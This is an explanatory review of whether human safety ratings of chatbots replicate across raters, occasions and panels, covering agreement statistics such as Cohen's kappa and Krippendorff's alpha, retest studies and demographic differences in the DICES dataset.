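# Do Human Safety Evaluations of Chatbots Replicate Across Time and Labs?

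## What would it mean for a human safety evaluation to replicate?

A human safety evaluation of a chatbot is any procedure in which people judge whether the chatbot behaves safely, or try to make it behave unsafely. Companies evaluate their own chatbots, government institutes evaluate those made by others, and academics evaluate any they can access. Developers use the results to train models, build filters and decide what to release. Replicating an evaluation means collecting new data to see whether the earlier result holds.

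Replication is hard to judge when a human safety evaluation has several results, as it usually does, because some can repeat while others don't.

### Rating, attacking and voting

The most direct way to evaluate a chatbot's safety is to have people read its replies and rate them. These people are called raters, and each reply or whole conversation they judge is an item. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists 360 replies that four language models (the programs that generate a chatbot's text) had written to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions. Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including severity of potential harm, empathy, and clarity about the limits of an AI. They agreed poorly, even though they had first practised together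 with the scoring guide for 90 minutes. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement among six clinicians rating 90 simulated conversations, in which a language model played a user who might be at risk of suicide.

Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its failures. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had 26 professional red teamers write 726 prompts meant to draw out help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. They sent every prompt to four chatbots, and 17 raters scored the harm in the replies on a five-point scale without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The main result of a red-teaming study is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that raters judge to have produced an unsafe reply. This result depends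 on the raters as well as the attackers, so it can fail to replicate if either group differs between studies.

Voting is a less demanding task for raters. A rater compares two models' replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and enough votes produce a ranking, or leaderboard. MultiPref, a public dataset that Jha (2026) reanalysed in *Whose Gold?*, contains 10,461 such comparisons among six models, with two crowd workers and two screened experts voting on each. The votes record which reply people prefer, which may not be the safer one. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, uses the format in a setting closer to safety. Two licensed psychologists chose between transcripts from two such chatbots, and they agreed on 47% of the 17 comparisons available for measuring their agreement. That is about the rate expected by chance, though 17 comparisons is a very small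 sample.

### New data or old data

Researchers use the terms for repeating a study inconsistently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation had called some of its own projects "reproducibility projects" although they collected new data. Under its current definitions, reproducing a finding means running the same analysis on the same data, testing robustness means running a defensible alternative analysis on the same data, and replicating means asking the same question of independent data. The first two are both forms of reanalysis. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes the same distinction between old and new data, and adds that replication may be a matter of degree, with the verdict depending partly on the standard used.

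Machine-learning researchers often define replication differently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts 101 papers on the subject into eight topics, and it counts work as replicated when a new team writes its own code and runs it on the original data. So a result can be called "replicated" in an AI paper even if nobody gathered a second set of judgments.

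Repeat evaluations of chatbots also differ in how much new data they collect. Recomputing an attack success rate from stored ratings is reanalysis. Asking new raters to judge the stored replies replicates only the judging. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) uses "replication" in this sense, to mean labelling the same items again with some change in the set-up. Sending the prompts to the chatbot again and having new people judge the new replies tests much more than the judging.

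A safety evaluation can replicate even if its judgments are wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, whether it captures what it is meant to capture. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different people on the same items, and test-retest reliability is one person's agreement with their own earlier answers. Raters can score well on both and still be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption or misread the instructions in the same way. For example, ten raters with no medical training might all pass a reply that recommends a dangerous dose, and ten more like them would pass it too.

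Researchers also can't settle validity by looking up the correct labels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that the concepts being measured are abstract and often contested, like "democracy" or "ideology" in political science. Evidence for validity has to come from elsewhere: whether the definition looks reasonable to outsiders, whether it covers the whole concept, and whether the scores predict anything. A successful replication doesn't answer any of these questions.

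### Labels, scores, rankings and decisions

A second team that collects new judgments can compare them with the old ones at four levels: the label on a single item, the chatbot's system-level score (its average over many items and raters), the ranking of several chatbots, and the decision based on these numbers.

Labels can vary considerably without changing the ranking. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. Experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them, but both groups ranked the six models in the same order. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on business decisions, the ten harshest evaluators and the ten most lenient also produced the same ranking of models. Researchers who evaluate search engines have seen this pattern for decades. Their assessors disagree about which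 documents are relevant, and a system's score changes with the assessor, often substantially. Yet *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that different assessors' rankings of the systems typically agree with a Kendall's tau above 0.9, where 1 means identical orderings. That figure may be a little optimistic. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), a report on one search competition, compared official labels with a second assessor's and found values only somewhat above 0.5 on some measures, though only 28 topics were re-assessed.

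None of these is a safety study, but the same mechanism applies to safety ratings too. A strict rater lowers every chatbot's score without changing their ranking. Disagreements between raters that don't favour any particular chatbot tend to cancel out when the scores are averaged.

How reassuring this is depends on how far apart the chatbots are. Two of the six models in Jha's ranking had win rates only 0.8 percentage points apart, and he estimates a 38% chance that a change of voters would have swapped them. If ten models were spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would change place would rise to 86%.

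The ranking can also change when the raters' labels stay the same or nearly the same. When two voters disagree, the analyst needs a rule for combining their votes into a single label. Jha tried five such rules on identical votes. Four gave the same ranking, and the fifth moved four of the six models. New labels can also change the ranking even when almost all of them match the old ones. Say a panel reads 1,000 replies from each of two chatbots and calls 20 of the first chatbot's replies unsafe and 22 of the second's. A new panel gives the same label to every reply except three of the second chatbot's, which it now calls safe. The panels agree on 1,997 of 2,000 replies, but the second chatbot now ranks as safer, with 19 unsafe replies to the first's 20.

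Whether any of this matters in practice depends on the decision. If the developer will release any chatbot with at most 3% unsafe replies, both chatbots pass with both panels, and the swapped ranking doesn't affect the decision. If the limit is 2%, the second chatbot fails with the first panel and passes with the second. A claim that an evaluation replicates is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) explicitly places replicability at the level of the ranking, and measures it as the chance that every statistically significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction in a repeat.

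### What can change between two runs

Seven things can differ between two runs of what looks like the same evaluation: the raters, the occasion, the written guidelines, the prompts, the chatbot's random sampling, the model version and the analysis.

The choice of rater can matter a lot. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist's scores for clarity about an AI's limits averaged 3.8 out of 5, and another's averaged 2.1. The stricter one gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought it was enough for the chatbot not to pose as a therapist and to suggest professional help. Both positions are defensible, so without either study being mistaken, a repeat that happened to recruit three people like the stricter rater would rate the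 chatbot much lower.

All three had the same guidelines, which left room for both readings. Bentley and colleagues left less room by using a form that broke the judgment into 30 specific points, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The form probably contributed to their better agreement, but the two studies are not replications of each other, and other differences may also have contributed. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians shared an employer, received feedback between batches, and judged whole conversations, while the psychiatrists judged single replies.

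The occasion matters because people tire and change their minds. Several people who described their labelling projects to Harvey and colleagues attributed good-faith errors to fatigue, and one said that a person's understanding of a concept changes as they apply it.

A second team may write new prompts or reuse the old ones. Even if it reuses them, a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. *EMPATH* treats this variation between runs as a safety property in its own right, because a steady median can hide dangerous behavior that appears only in some runs.

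Companies also replace their models. Ford and colleagues sent the same 726 prompts to a second generation of chatbots. The share of ratings above "not at all harmful" rose from 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the panel had also shrunk from 17 raters to 12. The study's statistical model allows for some raters being harsher than others, but because the chatbots and the panel changed together, it is harder to attribute the rise to the chatbots alone, even with the prompts fixed.

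The choice of analysis can reverse the comparison between the two models, even with the same data. Raters marked flat refusals separately, and 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o were refusals, against 0.4% for GPT-5. The figures above count refusals as harmless, which makes the newer model look worse. If refusals are excluded, the published counts give a harmful share of 52% for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-5, which makes the newer model look far better. Both analyses are reasonable. The first measures how often the chatbot does harm at all, and the second measures how often it does harm when it engages.

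### Agreement beyond chance

To say how far raters agree, the obvious number is the percentage of items on which they give the same label. It flatters them when one label is common, and in safety work "safe" usually is. Take two raters who judge the same 100 replies:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each calls 10% of the replies unsafe, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would often agree too. Both would say "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of replies and both would say "safe" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, for an expected agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

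kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

If half the replies had been unsafe, and the raters had agreed on 45 unsafe and 45 safe ones with the same ten disagreements, expected agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. When unsafe replies are rare, chance accounts for most of the agreement. That leaves only 18 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and the ten disagreements use up more than half of them. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the effect with two veterinary eye specialists who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs. Nearly all the dogs fell into one category, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the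 data by hand but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

The low value reflects real disagreement rather than a quirk of the formula. Of the 15 replies in the table above that at least one rater flagged, both raters flagged only 5. A developer who wanted to know which replies to fix would get a rather different list from each rater. The chatbot's overall score still repeats exactly, because both raters report that 10% of the replies are unsafe.

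Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Bentley and colleagues report an alpha of 0.77, so their clinicians disagreed about 23% as much as they would have by chance. The intraclass correlation, which suits numerical scores, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from raters and error. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the correlation over all eight qualities was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of the three psychiatrists, because averaging cancels some of the error.

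Rarity also distorts alpha. Raters in the study by Ford and colleagues agreed exactly on 64% of replies from Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 60% of those from Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. But alpha was 0.28 for Claude and 0.86 for Qwen, largely because 89% of the Claude ratings were in the bottom category. Another statistic, Gwet's AC2, which its users favour for lopsided data like these, reversed the order, with 0.96 for Claude and 0.84 for Qwen.

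This is a reason to question the usual cut-offs for "good" agreement. In a widely used 1977 table, Landis and Koch label anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", which would include the 0.44 above. Wong and colleagues note that journals typically require 0.6, while Bentley and colleagues set their threshold at 0.70 and Jafari and colleagues cite 0.67 for alpha. Kowalska and colleagues call such thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They are conventions, and no calculation shows that a safety decision becomes sound once agreement reaches one of them.

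Wong and colleagues propose judging agreement against a replication instead. They measure how well raters in one study agree with raters in another, then divide by the geometric mean of the agreement within each study. If agreement is 0.3 within each study and 0.3 between them, the ratio is 1. The second study then matches the first as closely as the agreement within each study allows, although 0.3 would fail every threshold just listed.

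## Do the same people give the same safety rating twice?

Two runs of an evaluation differ least when the same people rate the same stored replies under the same guidelines on a later date. Any change in the ratings then comes from the raters themselves. Very few researchers have tried this with chatbot safety ratings, and the result of the largest attempt is hard to interpret.

### Nineteen raters, four months apart

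*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) had people judge 990 conversations with a chatbot. Raters first said whether they could make sense of the conversation. They then answered "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" to 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, and misinformation or political references. The study collected 40 ratings for every question on each conversation, while most evaluations collect one to five per item. Four months later, the team ran the whole study again. Each phase used 96 raters in India and the United States and produced 990,000 answers (990 conversations × 25 questions × 40 raters).

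Nineteen people took part in both phases. The researchers counted the answers each person changed on conversations they had rated both times. Eleven of the 19 changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199.

Aroyo and colleagues report counts but no rates, and a count of contradictions means little without the number of opportunities, though the study's design limits that number. Each conversation had 25 questions, so ten contradictions could all come from one conversation, and some of the eleven raters may have been nearly perfect. The count of 3,199 is more informative, since it must involve at least 128 conversations. Nobody could have repeated more than 24,750 answers (990 conversations × 25 questions), so this rater changed at least 13% of their repeated answers, and more unless they rated every conversation in both phases. The average rater saw about 412 conversations per phase.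 Two random selections of that size would share about 172 conversations, or 4,300 answers, and 3,199 changes would be 74% of those. This is only a rough guide, because this rater may have rated far more conversations than average.

Even 13% would be high for this task. Aroyo and colleagues coded each rater's answers about a conversation as a string of 72 ones and zeros, three per safety question, and found an average distance of 0.0465 between different raters' strings. If that is a proportion of the string, as seems likely, two raters typically disagreed on about 7% of the safety questions. In that case, the least consistent of the 19 disagreed with their own earlier answers more often than two different people usually disagreed with each other. But the counts aren't enough to tell how consistent the typical rater was, because the eight people with fewer than ten contradictions may have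 been very steady or may have seen few of the same conversations twice.

The study also found that raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. With the usual three raters, the majority verdict on such a conversation would depend heavily on which three people the researchers recruited.

A panel of 40 people can split evenly on whether a reply is safe for two reasons. Twenty may firmly believe it is safe while the other 20 firmly believe it isn't, or all 40 may be unsure and answer almost at random. Either panel would probably split evenly again in a second vote, but everyone in the first would stay on the same side, while many people in the second would switch. Retesting the same people can therefore distinguish the two cases, which vote totals alone can't do.

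### Retests that report a rate

Researchers rarely check whether raters give the same answer twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation, and one was about abusive language. Fifteen gave too little detail to tell how much time passed between the two ratings, and in most of the others, raters gave both ratings in the same session.

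The same team then had sixteen crowd workers label 50 texts as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 German speakers fluent in English label 96 texts for hate speech twice, two to eight weeks apart. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) reports a retest in which the five researchers themselves relabelled 100 texts after at least a week. None of these texts came from a chatbot, so the studies are only indirect evidence.

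*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) involves chatbot replies but measures preference rather than safety. Ten people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

| Study | Judgment | People | Gap | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consistency is Key* | Offensive or not | 16 | 2 weeks | 74.4% |
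| Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran | Hateful or not | 22 | 2–8 weeks | 74.5% |
| Arhin and colleagues | Offensive or not | 5 | 1 week or more | 86–91% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Better of two replies | 10 | 3 days | 68.0% |

People who change a quarter of their answers may be getting fewer than a quarter wrong. If each person has a usual answer to every text and gives it 85% of the time, they will match themselves on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of texts, which is the figure for hate speech. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.49.

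Much of the apparent disagreement between crowd workers also comes from individual workers' inconsistency. In the offensive-language retest, two workers disagreed on 32% of the texts, and a single worker gave different labels on the two dates to 26%. For hate speech, the figures were 36% and 26%. If the researchers had collected only one round of labels, they might have attributed nearly all of the disagreement to differences in values or background.

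The researchers in the study by Arhin and colleagues were much more consistent, but they had written the guidelines and they rated a random sample of texts. *Consistency is Key* used 50 texts on which earlier labellers had disagreed. That choice probably lowered the result, though the hate-speech retest used almost all of an existing test set and got nearly the same number.

### Similar items, different scores

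Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalyzed ratings that other teams had collected, looking for self-contradiction. One dataset was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Its 1,500 participants chatted with language models and scored 68,371 replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Neither is quite a safety rating of a chatbot, because PRISM scores reflect how much people liked a reply, and the PluriHarms raters judged prompts without seeing any reply.

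The team used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include pairs that a careful rater should score differently. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies, so the rest compare ratings of different text. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from about 100 people rating seven pairs of prompts. In four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected a sensible rater to do.

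The three remaining pairs are a better test, because the prompts made the same request in different words. People's two scores were more than 15 points apart 29% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the whole panel also rated the first wording higher, averaging 80 versus 65, so raters may have seen a real difference that the researcher who matched the prompts missed. The pair about finding security flaws in an app is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because its two versions averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart, some favoring one version and some the other.

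Ghafouri and colleagues also report the median inconsistency rate across raters. In PRISM it is 56.4%, nearly three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two rates can differ this much because people with more pairs have more influence on the pooled rate but not on the median. Suppose one person is inconsistent on 9 of 90 similar pairs, and two others are each inconsistent on 1 of 2. The pooled rate is 11 out of 94, or 12%, and the median is 50%. In PluriHarms nearly everyone contributed about seven pairs, so the two rates are close, at 35.7% and 36.7%.

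Unequal numbers of pairs may not be the main reason in PRISM, though. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity threshold but covers 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. The rate for the typical rater probably comes from this larger pool. PRISM participants scored replies from up to four models to their opening prompt. If the larger pool includes those scores, many of its "inconsistencies" are people preferring one chatbot's reply to another's.

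### Forty-four identical replies

The strictest comparison in PRISM is between two scores that one person gave to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases, in which the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They searched only among pairs that were already inconsistent, which excluded identical replies with matching scores. The 44 cases therefore show what kinds of inconsistency exist, but not how common each kind is.

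They attributed 25 of the cases to non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no opinion but feel they should reply. One person scored the same polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences, which are judgments people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it looked balanced at one moment and evasive at another. In four cases the rater seemed to have misread the reply or misunderstood the task, and one case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

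These labels are interpretations. The researchers classed every greeting or thank-you as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about it. Some of the 44 may also come from a single occasion. As Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*, PRISM participants scored two replies from the same model at every turn after the first. Even with random sampling, two short replies can easily be identical, and a person who sees two sliders may feel they should give different scores.

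Ghafouri and colleagues also find that dropping inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measure inconsistency as the variation in a person's scores across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variation in random selections of that person's scores. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones can therefore look inconsistent, even if they would repeat every score exactly.

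People with low ratios also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Dropping people with high ratios therefore removes the more lenient half of the panel and moves verdicts towards "harmful". In simulations with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the low-ratio half voted, and 11 when only the high-ratio half did. Some verdicts would presumably change with any half of the panel, and testing random halves would have shown how many. The result is good evidence that small panels give unstable verdicts, but weak evidence that self-contradiction is the cause.

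### Why people change their answers

Inattention can't easily explain why the changes cluster on difficult items, though it is the simplest explanation for people changing their answers. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran tested for it by planting clear-cut examples of hate speech in both rounds and reporting results only for the 22 of 28 people who labelled all of them correctly. Those 22 still changed a quarter of their answers, and including the other six made little difference. Attention checks don't catch everyone who reads hastily, but PluriHarms also found fewer changes on an easy item. Only 5% of people scored two versions of a harmless question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart, against 22% and 24% for the other two reworded pairs. People who were clicking at random would have contradicted themselves on the harmless pair too.

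Memory can make raters look more consistent than they are, because a rater who recalls their first answer may just repeat it. *Consistency is Key* cites two earlier studies that tried several gaps between ratings, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. Both found that consistency fell as the gap grew. This is a good reason to distrust retests within a single session, but it doesn't prove that memory is responsible, because a longer gap also gives people more time to change their minds.

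The hate-speech retest is better evidence, and it suggests that two weeks is long enough for memory of the wording not to matter much. Half the texts came back translated, from English to German or the reverse. If people had been remembering the wording, they should have been more consistent on the unchanged texts, but they were slightly less consistent on those (72%) than on the translated ones (77%). Consistency also didn't fall any further between two weeks and eight, although there were few data points.

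If people make up judgments on the spot, their answers should change most when the choice is close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called one reply "much better" chose the same side again in 74% of 46 comparisons, against 59% of 29 for "slightly better". This is consistent with the prediction, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives more striking but less direct support. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice the swap on 91% of these 200 trials, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. Many justified the choice they hadn't made, sometimes with details found only in the reply they had rejected.

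For safety evaluations, Wu's experiment shows only that a fluent written reason is poor evidence that the rater had a settled judgment. It doesn't show that people would choose differently a second time. The page displayed only one reply, so a participant might have held a firm view but forgotten which text was which. Some of the explanations matched the original choice, which suggests that those people remembered more than they reported.

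People may also change their minds for good reasons. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence in texts, including some texts that they labelled both before and after the main job. Their agreement with themselves was low, with an average alpha of 0.44. Some of the change might have been learning, since they also got faster, from 6.6 minutes per text to 5.9. Their agreement with each other barely changed, from an alpha of 0.319 to 0.327, which suggests that experience did not teach them a common reading, though they may have learned different things.

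Experts in the same study were more self-consistent than non-experts (0.51 against 0.39), but expertise does not guarantee consistency. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert relabelled passages of Sumerian myths after five weeks to ten months, using a scheme the expert had designed. The new labels agreed with the expert's earlier ones at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29.

With only two rounds of ratings, researchers can't tell a change of mind from wavering. In a third round, someone who changed their mind should repeat their second answer, while someone who wavers will often return to their first. None of the offensive-language or hate-speech retests had a third round. On current evidence, wavering over close calls explains more of the inconsistency than carelessness or learning does, but nobody has tested these explanations against each other on chatbot safety ratings.

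### Adding a retest to an evaluation

For a basic retest, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 extra ratings add only $250 to a $5,000 job. For datasets that many others will rely on, they recommend repeating 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks.

If a rater's true consistency is 75%, the 15 to 20 repeats in the smaller version give an estimate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to tell a fairly steady rater from a very steady one. Pooling the repeats from all raters gives a much more precise estimate of the panel's consistency.

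The consistency of a panel's majority label also needs to be measured separately, because individual changes partly cancel out. When Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran took the majority label for each text, it was the same in both rounds for 88% of texts, with a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for individuals. The majority label changed for the other 12%, even though the same 22 people used the same definition both times.

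## Does a different panel of raters reach the same verdict?

When new people rate the same stored replies, the results can change because individual raters are inconsistent or because the new raters have different standards. Researchers can't separate these causes by comparing the two sets of labels directly. They have to compare the disagreement between the panels with the disagreement within each one.

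### Agreement between panels

Wong and colleagues designed cross-replication reliability for this comparison. It starts from cross-kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which every pair of ratings has one rating from each panel:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement comes from pairs of ratings on the same item. The expected disagreement comes from pairing every rating in one panel with every rating in the other, whatever the item. It shows how much the panels would disagree if their ratings had nothing to do with the content. The next step takes account of each panel's internal reliability:

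normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(reliability of panel A × reliability of panel B)

Suppose raters agree at 0.40 within one panel, at 0.50 within the other, and at 0.30 between the two. If the panels shared the same standards, we would expect agreement between them to be roughly the square root of 0.40 × 0.50, or about 0.45. The actual agreement of 0.30 is about 0.67 of that. This ratio also estimates how closely the panels' average scores would correlate if both panels were large enough for individual quirks to cancel out.

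Wong and colleagues tried the measure on short videos of faces, which raters in three cities labelled for emotions:

| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each | Agreement between | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
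| Contemplation | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.05, 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

Contentment is the worrying case because raters in each city agreed fairly well among themselves about which faces showed it, but agreed with raters in the other city no better than chance. A researcher with only one of these panels would have found respectable reliability and no sign of the poor agreement between cities.

The measure can mislead. Contemplation scores 0.90 although the raters hardly agreed, even within a city. The score means that two very large panels would probably give similar averages, which is of little use to someone with three raters. It is also unreliable, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error, and Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work.

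A low normalised value shows that two panels differ by more than their internal disagreement can explain. It doesn't show which panel is right or why they differ. The panels may hold different values, they may have understood a label or an instruction differently, or one may be stricter. Kappa counts a difference in strictness as disagreement even when both panels would put the replies in the same order, so two panels may rank the chatbots the same way even when the value is low.

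### Country, age, gender and ethnicity

The public dataset DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) provides direct evidence on chatbot safety. It combines Aroyo and colleagues' two rounds of ratings from India and the United States with a third round, in which U.S. raters balanced by ethnicity, gender and age judged 350 new conversations. In every conversation, a person tried to provoke the same chatbot into an unsafe reply.

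In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, most members of a three-person panel would call the reply unsafe about 78% of the time if the panel were all Black, and about 30% of the time if it were all White. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate their point, so the gap is presumably wider than usual.

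Papers give different numbers of DICES raters, partly because researchers filtered the raters differently. The three rounds used 96, 96 and 104 people. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a longer first version of the analysis by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), gives a total of 252. This fits if 13 people took part in both of the first two rounds and the researchers excluded 31 as unreliable (96 + 96 + 104 − 13 − 31 = 252). Aroyo and colleagues counted 19 returning raters, perhaps because they counted before the exclusions. The demographic table adds up to 253 people by gender, 254 by age and 256 by ethnicity, so a few returning raters may have described themselves differently the second time.

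The exclusions could have affected the results, because one of the warning signs the researchers looked for was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. They checked each flagged rater by hand before excluding anyone, but they may still have removed some sincere minority views along with careless work.

Homan and colleagues analysed each rater's overall verdict on each conversation, which was "unsafe" if the rater answered "unsafe" to any of the detailed questions. Their Bayesian multilevel model assigns each rater a level of strictness and each conversation a level of harmfulness, and estimates how far ethnicity, gender, age and education shift the verdict. The effects are in standard deviations on an underlying scale from safe to unsafe. Each has a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

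Ethnicity alone made no clear difference. Black men, for example, came out 0.19 standard deviations less likely than White men to say "unsafe", with an interval from 0.73 less to 0.36 more. Combinations of ethnicity and gender produced larger gaps. The published coefficients imply these chances of an "unsafe" verdict on a typical first-round conversation, for a college-educated rater of average age:

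| Ethnicity | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 12% |
| East Asian | 9% | 3% |
| South Asian | 13% | 33% |

The figures for women are uncertain. The extra effect for East Asian women is −0.78, with an interval from −1.46 to −0.13, but the dataset has only 24 East Asian raters in total. The extra effect for South Asian women is 0.50, with an interval from −0.07 to 1.08, so it could be zero. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that a model with these combinations predicts the verdicts about as well as one without them.

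In the first version of the analysis, the researchers reported that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to say "unsafe". They appear to have calculated this figure with a conversion meant for logistic models, but they fitted a probit model. Their coefficients imply that East Asian women were about 70% less likely to say it.

Age had a clearer effect. By the same coefficients, White men in Generation Z would call a typical conversation unsafe about 16% of the time, and those in Generation X or older about 6% of the time. According to one passage in both versions, older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts, but the coefficients and the discussion both indicate that younger raters were stricter.

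The published models don't estimate the effect of country separately. Homan and colleagues combined it with ethnicity in a "South Asian" category, which they describe as 92 people in India and five in the United States, but their demographic table lists only 46 South Asian raters. Probably about half of the Indian raters had no ethnicity on record and were left out of the model. The model's estimate for South Asian raters in the second round has an interval from −3.14 to 3.33, about as wide as the intervals for combinations with no raters.

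This undermines the most striking result in the first version, that South Asian raters had a 63% chance of calling a first-round conversation safe and an 11% chance of calling a third-round one safe. The third round had no raters in India, so the 11% must come from at most five people, while the 63% comes almost entirely from people in India.

Within DICES, the first two rounds come closest to a replication with a new panel, because mostly different people judged the same 990 conversations. White raters in the second round were 0.37 standard deviations less likely to say "unsafe" (interval 0.23 to 0.50), which lowers the chance for a typical conversation from about 9% to about 4%. If the developer had updated the chatbot between the rounds and collected new replies, it might have concluded that the update halved the rate of unsafe replies. Black raters were more likely to say "unsafe" in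 the second round, but only about seven of them took part in these rounds. Some of the shift may come from returning raters who changed their minds.

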